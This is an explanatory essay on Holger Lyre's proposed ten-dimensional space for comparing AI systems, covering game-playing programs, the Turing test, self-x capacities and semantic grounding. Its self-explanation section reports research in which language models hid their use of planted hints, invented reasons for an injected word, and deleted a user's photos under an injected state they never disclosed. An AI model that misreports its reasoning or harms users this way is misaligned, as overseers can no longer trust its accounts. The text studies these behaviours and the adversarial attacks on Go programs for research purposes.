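# Holger Lyre's "The State Space of Artificial Intelligence"

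## The paper, the machines it discusses and the case for a single scale

In *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, the philosopher Holger Lyre proposes a way to compare very different kinds of thinking systems, including chess computers, translation programs, animals and people. He gives each system a position in a space rather than ranking them all by intelligence. The space has three broad dimensions, two of which divide into narrower ones, for a total of ten.

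Holger Lyre's "The State Space of Artificial Intelligence" proposes an alternative to the single-scale view of artificial intelligence (AI). That view, common in talk about AI, places machines on one line from simple to clever. The human level is a point on the line, and the main question about a new machine is how high it ranks.

Lyre holds the chair of theoretical philosophy at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and belongs to its Center for Behavioral Brain Sciences. His speaker page at the Université du Québec à Montréal, *Holger Lyre*, lists work on the foundations of quantum theory, the mind and AI. His vocabulary of subspaces, coordinate axes and metrics reflects his work on physics.

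Lyre submitted the manuscript in October 2019, and a preprint went online that December as *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019). The journal accepted the paper in August 2020 and put it online on 7 September. Lyre built the preprint around its title question, whether a program that wins at the board game Go is really playing it. That question takes up the longest section, and he sketches the state space only at the end. In the journal version, he argues for each broad dimension separately, and the question about Go is one example among several. The preprint also lists seven "self-x" properties, such as self-learning and self-repair. Lyre dropped self-understanding from the published list, leaving six.

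A "state space" is normally the set of conditions that one system can be in. For example, Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, defines the state space of a game as all the positions that players can reach from the opening one, so each point is a single arrangement of the board. In Lyre's space, each point is a whole system. The chess computer Deep Blue is the same point whatever position it is calculating. Lyre concedes in a footnote that the term might mislead readers who reserve it for the states of one system. He treats the entire field of AI as one "mega system", with particular AI systems as its states, and says that "possibility space of AI" would be just as accurate but less catchy. He also stretches the word "artificial" to cover natural minds, including human ones, which count as special cases and have their own places in the space.

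### The machines

Lyre opens by contrasting two programs that each became famous for beating a champion. Deep Blue, which IBM built, belongs to symbolic AI, the tradition in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. (Lyre uses the nickname GOFAI, for "Good Old Fashioned AI".) In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It searched from the position on the board, generating possible continuations, typically six to eight moves deep counting both players' moves, and scoring the resulting positions. It then picked the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well. Lyre gives its speed as more than 100 million positions a second on average, and Plaat puts the capacity of the 1997 machine at 200 million.

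The scoring rule, or evaluation function, drew on the expertise of chess grandmasters. Lyre slightly oversimplifies in describing Deep Blue as a non-learning system, because its engineers used a database of master games to tune the weights in the evaluation function. Plaat thinks this would justify calling the win a success for machine learning as well as for brute force. But the tuning improved only the machine's chess, and Deep Blue remains a standard example of narrow AI, a system confined to one task or a small family of tasks. General AI, usually shortened to AGI, would handle a very wide range of tasks. Lyre thinks it is a mistake to treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, as many people do.

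AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, relies on deep learning. Its core is a neural network, made of simple, connected computing units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the network's outputs. "Deep" means that the network has more than two or three layers, and sometimes hundreds.

There are several ways to train such a network. In supervised learning the trainer supplies each input with its correct output, such as a photograph and its label. In unsupervised learning the trainer supplies only inputs, and the system has to extract patterns from them. In self-supervised learning the system predicts one part of the input from the rest, such as a missing word from the words around it, so the correct output comes from the input itself. In reinforcement learning the system acts and receives a reward that depends on how well it did, but it isn't shown the right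 action.

AlphaGo first learned to recommend expert-like moves from a database of millions of moves from human games, then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. According to Plaat, experts had thought such a win was at least ten years off. Go has too many possible positions for Deep Blue's strategy to work. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked so strange that many players thought someone had misplaced the stone, and it changed the course of the game. Lyre cites the move as an example of a creative solution.

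In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with the rules, learned only by playing against itself, and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and once fully trained it lost none of their 100 games. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

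Lyre writes that AlphaZero "masters" the three games, which is true of the algorithm. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, so no single trained network played all three. The instances shared the algorithm and nearly all of its settings. How general AlphaZero is therefore depends on whether one is judging the algorithm or a trained network.

An earlier DeepMind system, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), learned to play Atari video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the pixels on the screen, the changes in score and the possible actions, but no information about any particular game. Using the same architecture and training settings for every game, it outperformed earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By 2015 the developers had tried it on 49 games. One was Breakout, where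 the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball went through and removed bricks from behind.

Lyre presents the tunnel as another creative and original solution. Later tests give some reason to doubt this. *ToyBox* (2018) tested whether trained agents could aim at the last brick of a nearly complete tunnel in Breakout, and repeated the test with tunnels at different positions across the wall. An agent that understood what tunnels are for should have managed it anywhere, but the agents sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. So the tunnel may come from a habit of hitting towards one spot. The high score is real either way, but it is weaker evidence of planning than the anecdote suggests.

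Two of Lyre's examples deal with language. Google Translate moved to neural networks in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that, in comparisons by human raters, the neural system made roughly 60% fewer errors than the old phrase-based one on several popular language pairs. The new system learns from large collections of text in two languages rather than from grammar rules written by programmers. Google Duplex makes telephone calls on a user's behalf. In demonstrations in 2018 it booked a restaurant table and a hairdresser's appointment, with natural pauses and the occasional "hmm", and Lyre judges that the people who answered could not have guessed they were talking to a machine. Both systems interest him because they handle words fluently while it is unclear what, if anything, the words mean to them. He has since asked the same question about large language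 models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and gave a talk on them in June 2024.

### One number for every agent

Deep Blue and Google Translate have no task in common, so ranking them on one line may look hopeless. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a precise way to do it. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for what these shared. Their summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the summary into a formula:

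Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, which can be any system that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, and μ stands for an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. An intelligent player will notice after a while if the coins are biased and change the guess. Chess can be described in the same way, with a reward for winning.

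V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can dominate the sum. Σ adds up the products over all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate, of which there are infinitely many.

Infinitely many environments cannot have equal positive weights that add up to a finite total, so the weights depend on K(μ). This is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the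 same four numbers and gives 58 next, but a test-taker who wrote 58 would get no credit. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler hypothesis.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe, giving it a weight of 2^(−3), and another takes 10, giving it a weight of 2^(−10). A specialist that scores a perfect 1 in the 10-bit environment and 0 everywhere else gets a total of 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A mediocre learner that scores 0.5 in the 3-bit environment and 0 everywhere else gets 0.5 × 2^(−3), or about 0.06, which is 64 times as much. Deep Blue likewise scores very low, because chess is a complicated environment with a small weight and Deep Blue scores next to nothing outside it. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one. They regard this as the correct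 result, since they set out to measure generality. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

A single number is appealing because it makes any two agents comparable, however different their bodies, senses or tasks. It also gives a simple test of progress, since a new machine is an advance if its number is higher. An IQ score places a person relative to a population, but Υ measures the agent itself and does not change when other agents improve. A defender of the single scale can grant that minds have many aspects and still want an overall figure. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this with a general factor at the top of a hierarchy of more specialized abilities.

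Legg and Hutter also answer the objection that the formula leaves out understanding. If understanding measurably affects what an agent achieves in some environment, the sum already includes that effect. If it has no such effect in any environment, they do not see why it should matter to someone who wants to build capable machines. Lyre disagrees with them most on this point, since he denies that outward performance is enough to establish intelligence.

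The measure has problems, some of which its inventors point out. No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ is a definition rather than a test, and in practice one could only estimate it from a sample of environments. The complexity of an environment also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe it, and changing the language can reverse the order of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. Popular versions of the single-scale view mark a human level on the scale, but the formula does not provide one. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human brain is quite specialized for information from the human senses, and they leave open whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

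Lyre does not discuss their formula. He gives each system a position along three main dimensions instead of a rank. The dimensions are generalization, the range of problems a system can master; semantic grounding, whatever gives its internal states or words their meaning; and self-x-capacity, its ability to change, maintain or account for itself. One system can be ahead of another in generalization and behind it in the other two, and Lyre offers no formula for adding them up.

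## Generalization and the six self-x-capacities

Lyre begins his case for the first dimension, self-learning, by contrasting Deep Blue with AlphaGo. He then turns to a thought experiment from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) about a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up its replies.

### Learning and the look-up table

Block was criticizing the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. On a common reading of Turing, any machine that passes is intelligent.

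People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many possible one-hour conversations. Block imagines a very large team listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. Any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" even though it never gives a bad answer.

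Philosophers call this machine "blockhead". Nobody could build it, because on one rough estimate that Block discusses, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence takes account of how someone produces a performance. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of Jones as a genius. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner processing, shows that it isn't intelligent.

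Lyre agrees with Block that some internal structures don't produce intelligence, however good the output. In the preprint he applied Block's blockhead objection directly to Deep Blue, as a system that "merely uses a look-up tree algorithm" plus built-in expert knowledge. In the article he concedes that the objection may not apply so simply. He is right to concede this, since Deep Blue calculated moves that no programmer had stored. He still denies that Deep Blue plays chess, because it does nothing to explore the game for itself. AlphaGo does explore its game. Lyre thinks the objection fails to the extent that a system learns for itself, meaning that it explores its training data or even generates them, as in self-play.

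Block's paper supports this only in part. He expects that people who build an intelligent machine will give it ways of learning and solving problems, and says its intelligence will then be its own. But he adds in a footnote that a blockhead produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent. It is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, regardless of where the table came from. By the same reasoning, a machine that filled in the table itself would be no more intelligent. The crude program in Legg and Hutter's comparison records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. It gathers its own data, so it is a self-learner in Lyre's sense, but its processing is hardly richer than blockhead's.

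Learning is therefore evidence of a suitable inner structure but doesn't guarantee one. Lyre acknowledges that researchers know AlphaGo's inner structure only in outline. This "black box problem" has given rise to explainable AI, a field that tries to work out how trained networks reach their results. Without such an analysis, his verdict on AlphaGo rests mostly on how DeepMind trained it.

The self-learning axis runs from rigid rule-based programs through supervised and unsupervised learning to self-learning. Deep Blue is near the bottom and AlphaGo is much higher. Lyre, writing in 2020, places higher animals above the deep learning systems of the time, and people above those animals. He sets no upper limit on the axis.

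This ordering conflates how a system was trained with how much it can still learn, a problem Lyre doesn't discuss. AlphaGo taught itself by playing, but a trained network's connection strengths normally stay fixed in use, so it need not learn anything from later games. A network that learned from labeled photographs and keeps adjusting whenever a user corrects it ranks lower by training method, although it is still learning. The sequence from supervised to self-learning classifies training methods. But the high place of animals makes sense only if the axis measures present ability to learn, and so does Lyre's later definition of self-learning as the extent to which a system can change its own configuration.

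### Generalization and a wider Turing test

Lyre supports the generalization axis by comparing AI with the history of computing. Early calculating devices did one job, such as the four operations of arithmetic. Charles Babbage's design for the Analytical Engine was a step toward general-purpose computers, which can run any program. Lyre sees the move from narrow to general AI as a comparable advance, though a gradual one with no natural end point. His example is the step from Deep Blue to AlphaGo Zero, which could take up new games without a change in its basic architecture. He grants that AlphaZero was still far from general AI, because it generalized only with respect to a target its developers had specified.

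Lyre also mentions AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They show how widely DeepMind could apply its methods, but they are separate systems, so what one can do doesn't raise the other's value for generalization.

Lyre would measure breadth with a wider version of the Turing test. For general AI, it would add practical skills, such as navigating natural surroundings, making or repairing things and taking part in social life. He wants a wider test because simple programs have done well in the ordinary one. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. According to Block, if someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in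 private. The Goostman chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge.

A wider test is harder to pass by trickery, but Block's argument still applies. Block extends his machine to a robot, arguing that an intelligent being's senses could, like a digital camera, deliver only finitely many different signals in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable action for every sequence of signals. Lyre accepts that any Turing test, however wide, examines only outward behavior. He concludes that passing is not sufficient for intelligence and that one also needs to understand the relevant internal structure.

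Lyre does regard passing the Turing test as necessary for a system to be called cognitive. Turing himself treated passing as sufficient but not necessary, because he allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly in the test. Block gives reasons not to treat any disposition to behave intelligently as necessary. For example, a machine might believe that acting intelligently was against its interests, and a paralyzed person can think without being able to reply.

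The requirement also conflicts with Lyre's own space, though he doesn't mention this. He ranks the semantic skills of apes, ravens and ants, in that order. None of these animals could pass the ordinary test, let alone one that adds human practical and social skills. If passing is necessary, they are not cognitive, and it is unclear why they have places in a space of intelligent systems. Lyre could reasonably keep the requirement for systems that someone claims are as intelligent as people, but it would then no longer be a condition on intelligence in general.

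### From self-learning to six capacities

Lyre first sketches the space with three axes: self-learning, generalization and grounding. He then broadens self-learning into a main dimension by drawing on organic computing, a computer science research program on self-organizing systems. Its researchers speak of "self-x-properties", where x stands for whatever the system does to or for itself. Their lists of these properties vary, and include self-learning, self-configuring, self-optimizing, self-healing and self-protecting.

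Lyre revises such a list. He finds self-healing and self-protecting hard to tell apart, and he points out that all these properties concern a system's configuration, so self-configuring is too general to be a separate item. He starts with three capacities and adds three more for different reasons.

| Self-x-capacity | Lyre's reason for including it |
| --- | --- |
| Self-learning | It separates AlphaGo from Deep Blue |
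| Self-repairing | Living systems do it |
| Self-replicating | Living systems do it |
| Self-exploratory | The wider Turing test requires a system to explore its surroundings |
| Self-explanatory | A system that could account for its own actions would help with the black box problem |
| Self-conscious | Self-explanation raises the question of whether AI systems should also be conscious of themselves |

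Lyre's state space has ten dimensions: the six self-x-capacities, three kinds of grounding (functional role, causal and social), and generalization, which he leaves undivided.

The preprint had one more item, self-understanding, which would have brought the total to eleven, though Lyre stated no total there. He doesn't say in the article why he removed it. Perhaps he thought self-explanation and self-consciousness already covered it, but that would raise the question of why those two don't overlap with each other.

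The change illustrates a weakness in the list. Lyre collects the capacities one by one, without a principle that generates them. Changing one's own configuration fits learning and repair well but explanation poorly, since a system can explain what it did without changing itself. Taken literally, the replication axis also ranks a computer virus above every person, because the virus can copy itself unaided and no human can. Lyre calls the number six "a first proposal open to further examination", but he is more confident that there are three main dimensions.

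### The dimensions Lyre leaves out

Under the heading "Missing dimensions?", Lyre answers objections he expects, including that the space has no axis for computing power, speed or accuracy. He replies that a pocket calculator is faster and more accurate at arithmetic than almost anyone, but nobody thinks it intelligent for that reason. He argues that such features matter only to the extent that they improve a system's generalization, grounding or self-x-capacities.

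The calculator example shows that speed alone doesn't make a system intelligent, but speed could still matter when comparing two otherwise identical systems, one of which answers in a second and the other in a century. Lyre's standard would also count against self-replication, one of his own axes, because copying itself doesn't make a virus intelligent.

Psychologists and neuroscientists might also complain that attention, memory, control and decision-making are missing from the space. Lyre agrees that understanding these mechanisms will help people build better AI, and he cites researchers who recommend borrowing from the brain. But he treats these mechanisms, along with perception, action and language, as means by which a system comes to generalize, have grounding or change itself. This is his best reply, because a space meant for every possible intelligent system shouldn't assume that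 all of them work as people do. An unfamiliar kind of mind might learn and generalize without anything that a psychologist would recognize as attention. But two systems could then share a position in the space while having very different memories.

His arguments about language and embodiment (the idea that thinking depends on having a body) are weaker. He says that if language turns out to be necessary for social grounding, then social grounding is the more general concept and covers language. That doesn't follow, because oxygen is necessary for fire, yet fire is not a more general concept than oxygen. Lyre also expects that advanced self-repair and self-replication will require a body. Software can already restore its own damaged files and copy itself without limbs or sense organs, so he would have to show that the advanced forms are different.

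### Measuring one axis

Lyre doesn't explain how to give a system a value for any of the six capacities. Self-explanation is a useful case, because researchers have tried to measure something close to it. The system's account of itself has to be accurate and depend on the internal state it describes. Fluency isn't enough, since blockhead's programmers could store explanations as easily as puns. To check the account, an experimenter needs independent knowledge of the system's internal state.

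Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with the problem by creating the state himself. He tested Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. As such a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To get a pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded the activations when he asked the model to tell him about a certain word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then identify the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written the word could have inferred the answer from its own output.

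Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 different words, at the most favorable layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one, and injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so some of its reports did depend on its internal state. But Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the details, as when it called a pattern derived from text in capital letters "overly intense". He also didn't show directly that the model has an internal representation of its own state, which is one of his four criteria for introspection.

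Beyond detection, Lyre wants a self-explanatory system to explain and justify its actions. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to that. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it. Models also leave out real influences on their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes tests in which researchers planted hints in the question. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning.

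Even plain detection is hard to reduce to one number. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 reported an injection on up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It often detected something unusual without identifying what it was. A value for self-explanation would have to combine detection and identification, and Lyre gives no rule for combining them.

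Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also raise some doubt about what the models notice. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had detected injections fairly well often labeled these trials as injections too. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. They couldn't run their version on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their results cast doubt on his interpretation but don't refute it.

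A state can also affect what a model does without the model reporting it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a pattern associated with descriptions of pain into Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a pattern for sadness. In 2,880 separate trials, Ferrara asked the model what had changed, and it never named pain. Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly using the model's activations. In two smaller models, Ferrara trained a small add-on that reported the injected state correctly on every task he had held back for testing. Whether those models rank low or high for self-explanation depends, as with self-learning, on whether the axis measures what a system does now or what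 it could learn to do.

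## Semantic grounding: functional, causal and social

Blockhead, the machine that looks up its replies, could chat about trees without any contact with a tree. Lyre thinks it falls short because, without such contact, it can't grasp what its words mean. Genuine intelligence, in his view, needs semantic grounding at some point. He distinguishes functional, causal and social grounding, and his answer to whether AlphaGo actually plays Go depends on which kind is meant.

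### Meaning within a game

In Lyre's account, a system has functional role grounding to the extent that its internal states have meaning in the way a chess knight does. A piece is a knight because it has a different shape from the other pieces and the rules give it a role in the game. It doesn't refer to anything outside chess. The word "tree" does refer to something outside language, and English grammar settles where the word can stand in a sentence but not what it refers to.

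A person playing Breakout sees a ball, a paddle and a wall, while DQN received only pixels and never had contact with a real ball. Lyre thinks it is too quick to conclude from this that DQN plays without understanding. DQN may have learned to pick out stable patterns of pixels and link them to regular behavior, and it would then have the concepts of ball and paddle in the functional sense. He says that analyzing its higher layers could show whether it has them. The agents' failure to aim at the tunnel in the ToyBox tests suggests that such concepts may be quite limited.

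Go stones, like chess pieces, don't refer to anything. Lyre concludes that their functional roles supply everything essential to their meaning in the game. By this standard, AlphaGo plays Go if its network has learned those roles. Lyre had no evidence from inside the network, but researchers have since examined AlphaZero's.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a network that had never been trained on human games. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated each position's value for each concept, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Some of the definitions came from the chess program Stockfish, and the team wrote another 116. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activations.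 They then tested each probe on 30,000 other positions.

A probe might succeed only because a concept is easy to read off the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network. Probes on the trained network did well for many concepts on which these controls did poorly. The improvement typically began about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. An earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that one probe accounted for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

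The team also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The values settled close to the ones beginners learn, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero. This is good evidence of functional roles, since a queen is worth more than a pawn only because of what it can do in the game.

A successful probe shows only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so the network might contain the information without using it to choose moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this by intervening. They used puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme, and pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction that represented the theme. This could make AlphaZero choose the correct move more often, and the gain was largest where the direction captured the theme most accurately.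 At least some of these concepts therefore affect its play.

The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes a search for concepts that people lack. The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered, to find directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. In one example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. A grandmaster given the puzzle moved the bishop straight to the retreat square.

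Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, improving on eight of the 13 concepts, staying the same on three and getting worse on two. The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. If the result holds up, AlphaZero has found patterns that apply to new positions and that even very strong players had missed, which would be evidence against the idea that it merely calculates.

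### Where the roles break down

Other experiments show that a program can play far better than any person and still have a large gap in its grasp of the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be far stronger than the best human players, even though amateurs can beat the adversary.

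The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps but doesn't solve the problem. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, playing without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

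KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new ones that beat the improved versions. They tested three defenses:

| Defense | Result against a newly trained adversary |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's training on ring positions | The adversary won 56% of games, even against deep search |
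| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | The adversary won 81% of games against moderate search, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | The adversary won 78% of games, even against deep search |

Most of the successful attacks still used rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognize. Because changing the network type didn't help, they suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

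Whether the opponent can capture a group of stones is central to Go. KataGo usually judges this correctly but badly misjudges rings of stones, so what it has learned matches the real role in ordinary games but not everywhere. Lyre can accept this, since he thinks grounding comes in degrees. A stricter critic would say that KataGo never had the concept, only a substitute that gives the same answer in most positions. The experiments don't settle which description is better, but they show that winning, even against champions, is poor evidence of a complete grasp of the roles. The researchers didn't test AlphaGo itself, but versions of the attack worked on several other strong Go programs.

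### Meaning and the outside world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990 by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Functional roles alone don't solve this problem, because they only connect symbols to one another.

Harnad drew on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book. People pass in Chinese characters, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass out. Even if the replies are excellent, he understands none of them. He concludes that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for meaning.

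Some critics answer that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man inside doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rule book and still not understand. According to the "robot reply", a computer would learn what the symbols mean if it controlled a robot that moved around a market in Beijing. Searle answers that the robot's camera would only give the computer more meaningless symbols. Lyre finds this answer odd, because Searle pictures a little man inside the robot who has to do the understanding. But Lyre thinks the robot reply helps Searle in one respect, because if a system needs a body and social contact to have meaning, symbol manipulation alone isn't enough.

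Lyre sees Google Translate as a partial real-life Chinese room. It has no senses, yet for practical purposes its translations can be indistinguishable from a person's. He explains this by its training texts, which were written by people who had seen trees and rain, so the patterns in the texts reflect patterns in the world as well as grammar. This gives translation systems indirect causal grounding. AlphaGo has none, but this is no reason to deny that it plays Go, because Go stones don't refer to anything.

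### Playing as a shared practice

Social grounding, which Lyre takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, leads to the opposite verdict. Wittgenstein argued that words get their meaning from how a community uses them. Any record of past use is finite, so it fits many different rules. KataGo's record in ordinary games, for instance, fits both the correct rule for judging when a group is safe and one that fails for ring-shaped groups. For Wittgenstein, a public practice in which people can correct one another settles which rule someone is following.

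Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates a copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. One inhabitant does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. On Lyre's reading, this "two-minute man" isn't calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him. Similarly, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it takes no part in the shared practice of the game. Nothing found inside its network could change this conclusion, since the two-minute man isn't calculating even though he matches the mathematician in every internal respect.

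Lyre calls Wittgenstein's view radical and doesn't try to settle whether it is right. He applies the idea of social grounding unevenly. He credits translation systems with a rudimentary, indirect form of it because they learned from texts written by members of a language community. AlphaGo learned partly from games played by members of the Go community, yet he says that no system in the Alpha series has any grounding beyond functional roles. By his own reasoning, AlphaGo should have some indirect social grounding, and AlphaZero, which learned without human games, should have less.

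### Language models

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) finds that large language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, and concludes that they understand language "at least in an elementary sense". Their functional grounding comes from learning how words and sentences relate, for example that "ants are animals" follows from "ants are insects". Their social grounding comes from people's growing use of them as conversation partners and from training in which people rate their answers. Lyre compares this social grounding to that of young children.

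Lyre's main argument is that language models develop world models, internal structures that resemble parts of the world. He cites work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that text-trained models reflect the structure of human color perception. For example, orange would be represented between red and yellow. Lyre thinks the success of language models would be mysterious without world models.

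Resemblance alone can't establish what a structure is about, because unrelated things can have the same pattern of relations. A map of one town might happen to fit another, but it is a map of the town the mapmaker surveyed. Lyre therefore also needs the causal chain from the world through human writers to the model. The resemblance shows that the model has learned something structured, and the chain connects that structure to colors rather than something else.

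Lyre illustrates the chain with Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, radio and a telephone but no pictures. Lyre thinks Papageno's words have indirect causal grounding, like those of a language model. Lyre then improves Papageno's situation step by step. Pictures and video bring him closer to the world, though someone could have faked them all. Direct perception brings him closer still, but without movement he is like a completely paralyzed patient. Finally, he gets a fully working body. Lyre concludes that the path from indirect to direct grounding is gradual.

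The comparison understates how hard it is for language models to learn what words mean. Papageno has a body, so even in the bare room he can feel hunger and touch the walls. He can learn a few words, such as "hungry" and "hard", from direct experience and use them to make sense of others. A model trained only on text can't learn any words this way.

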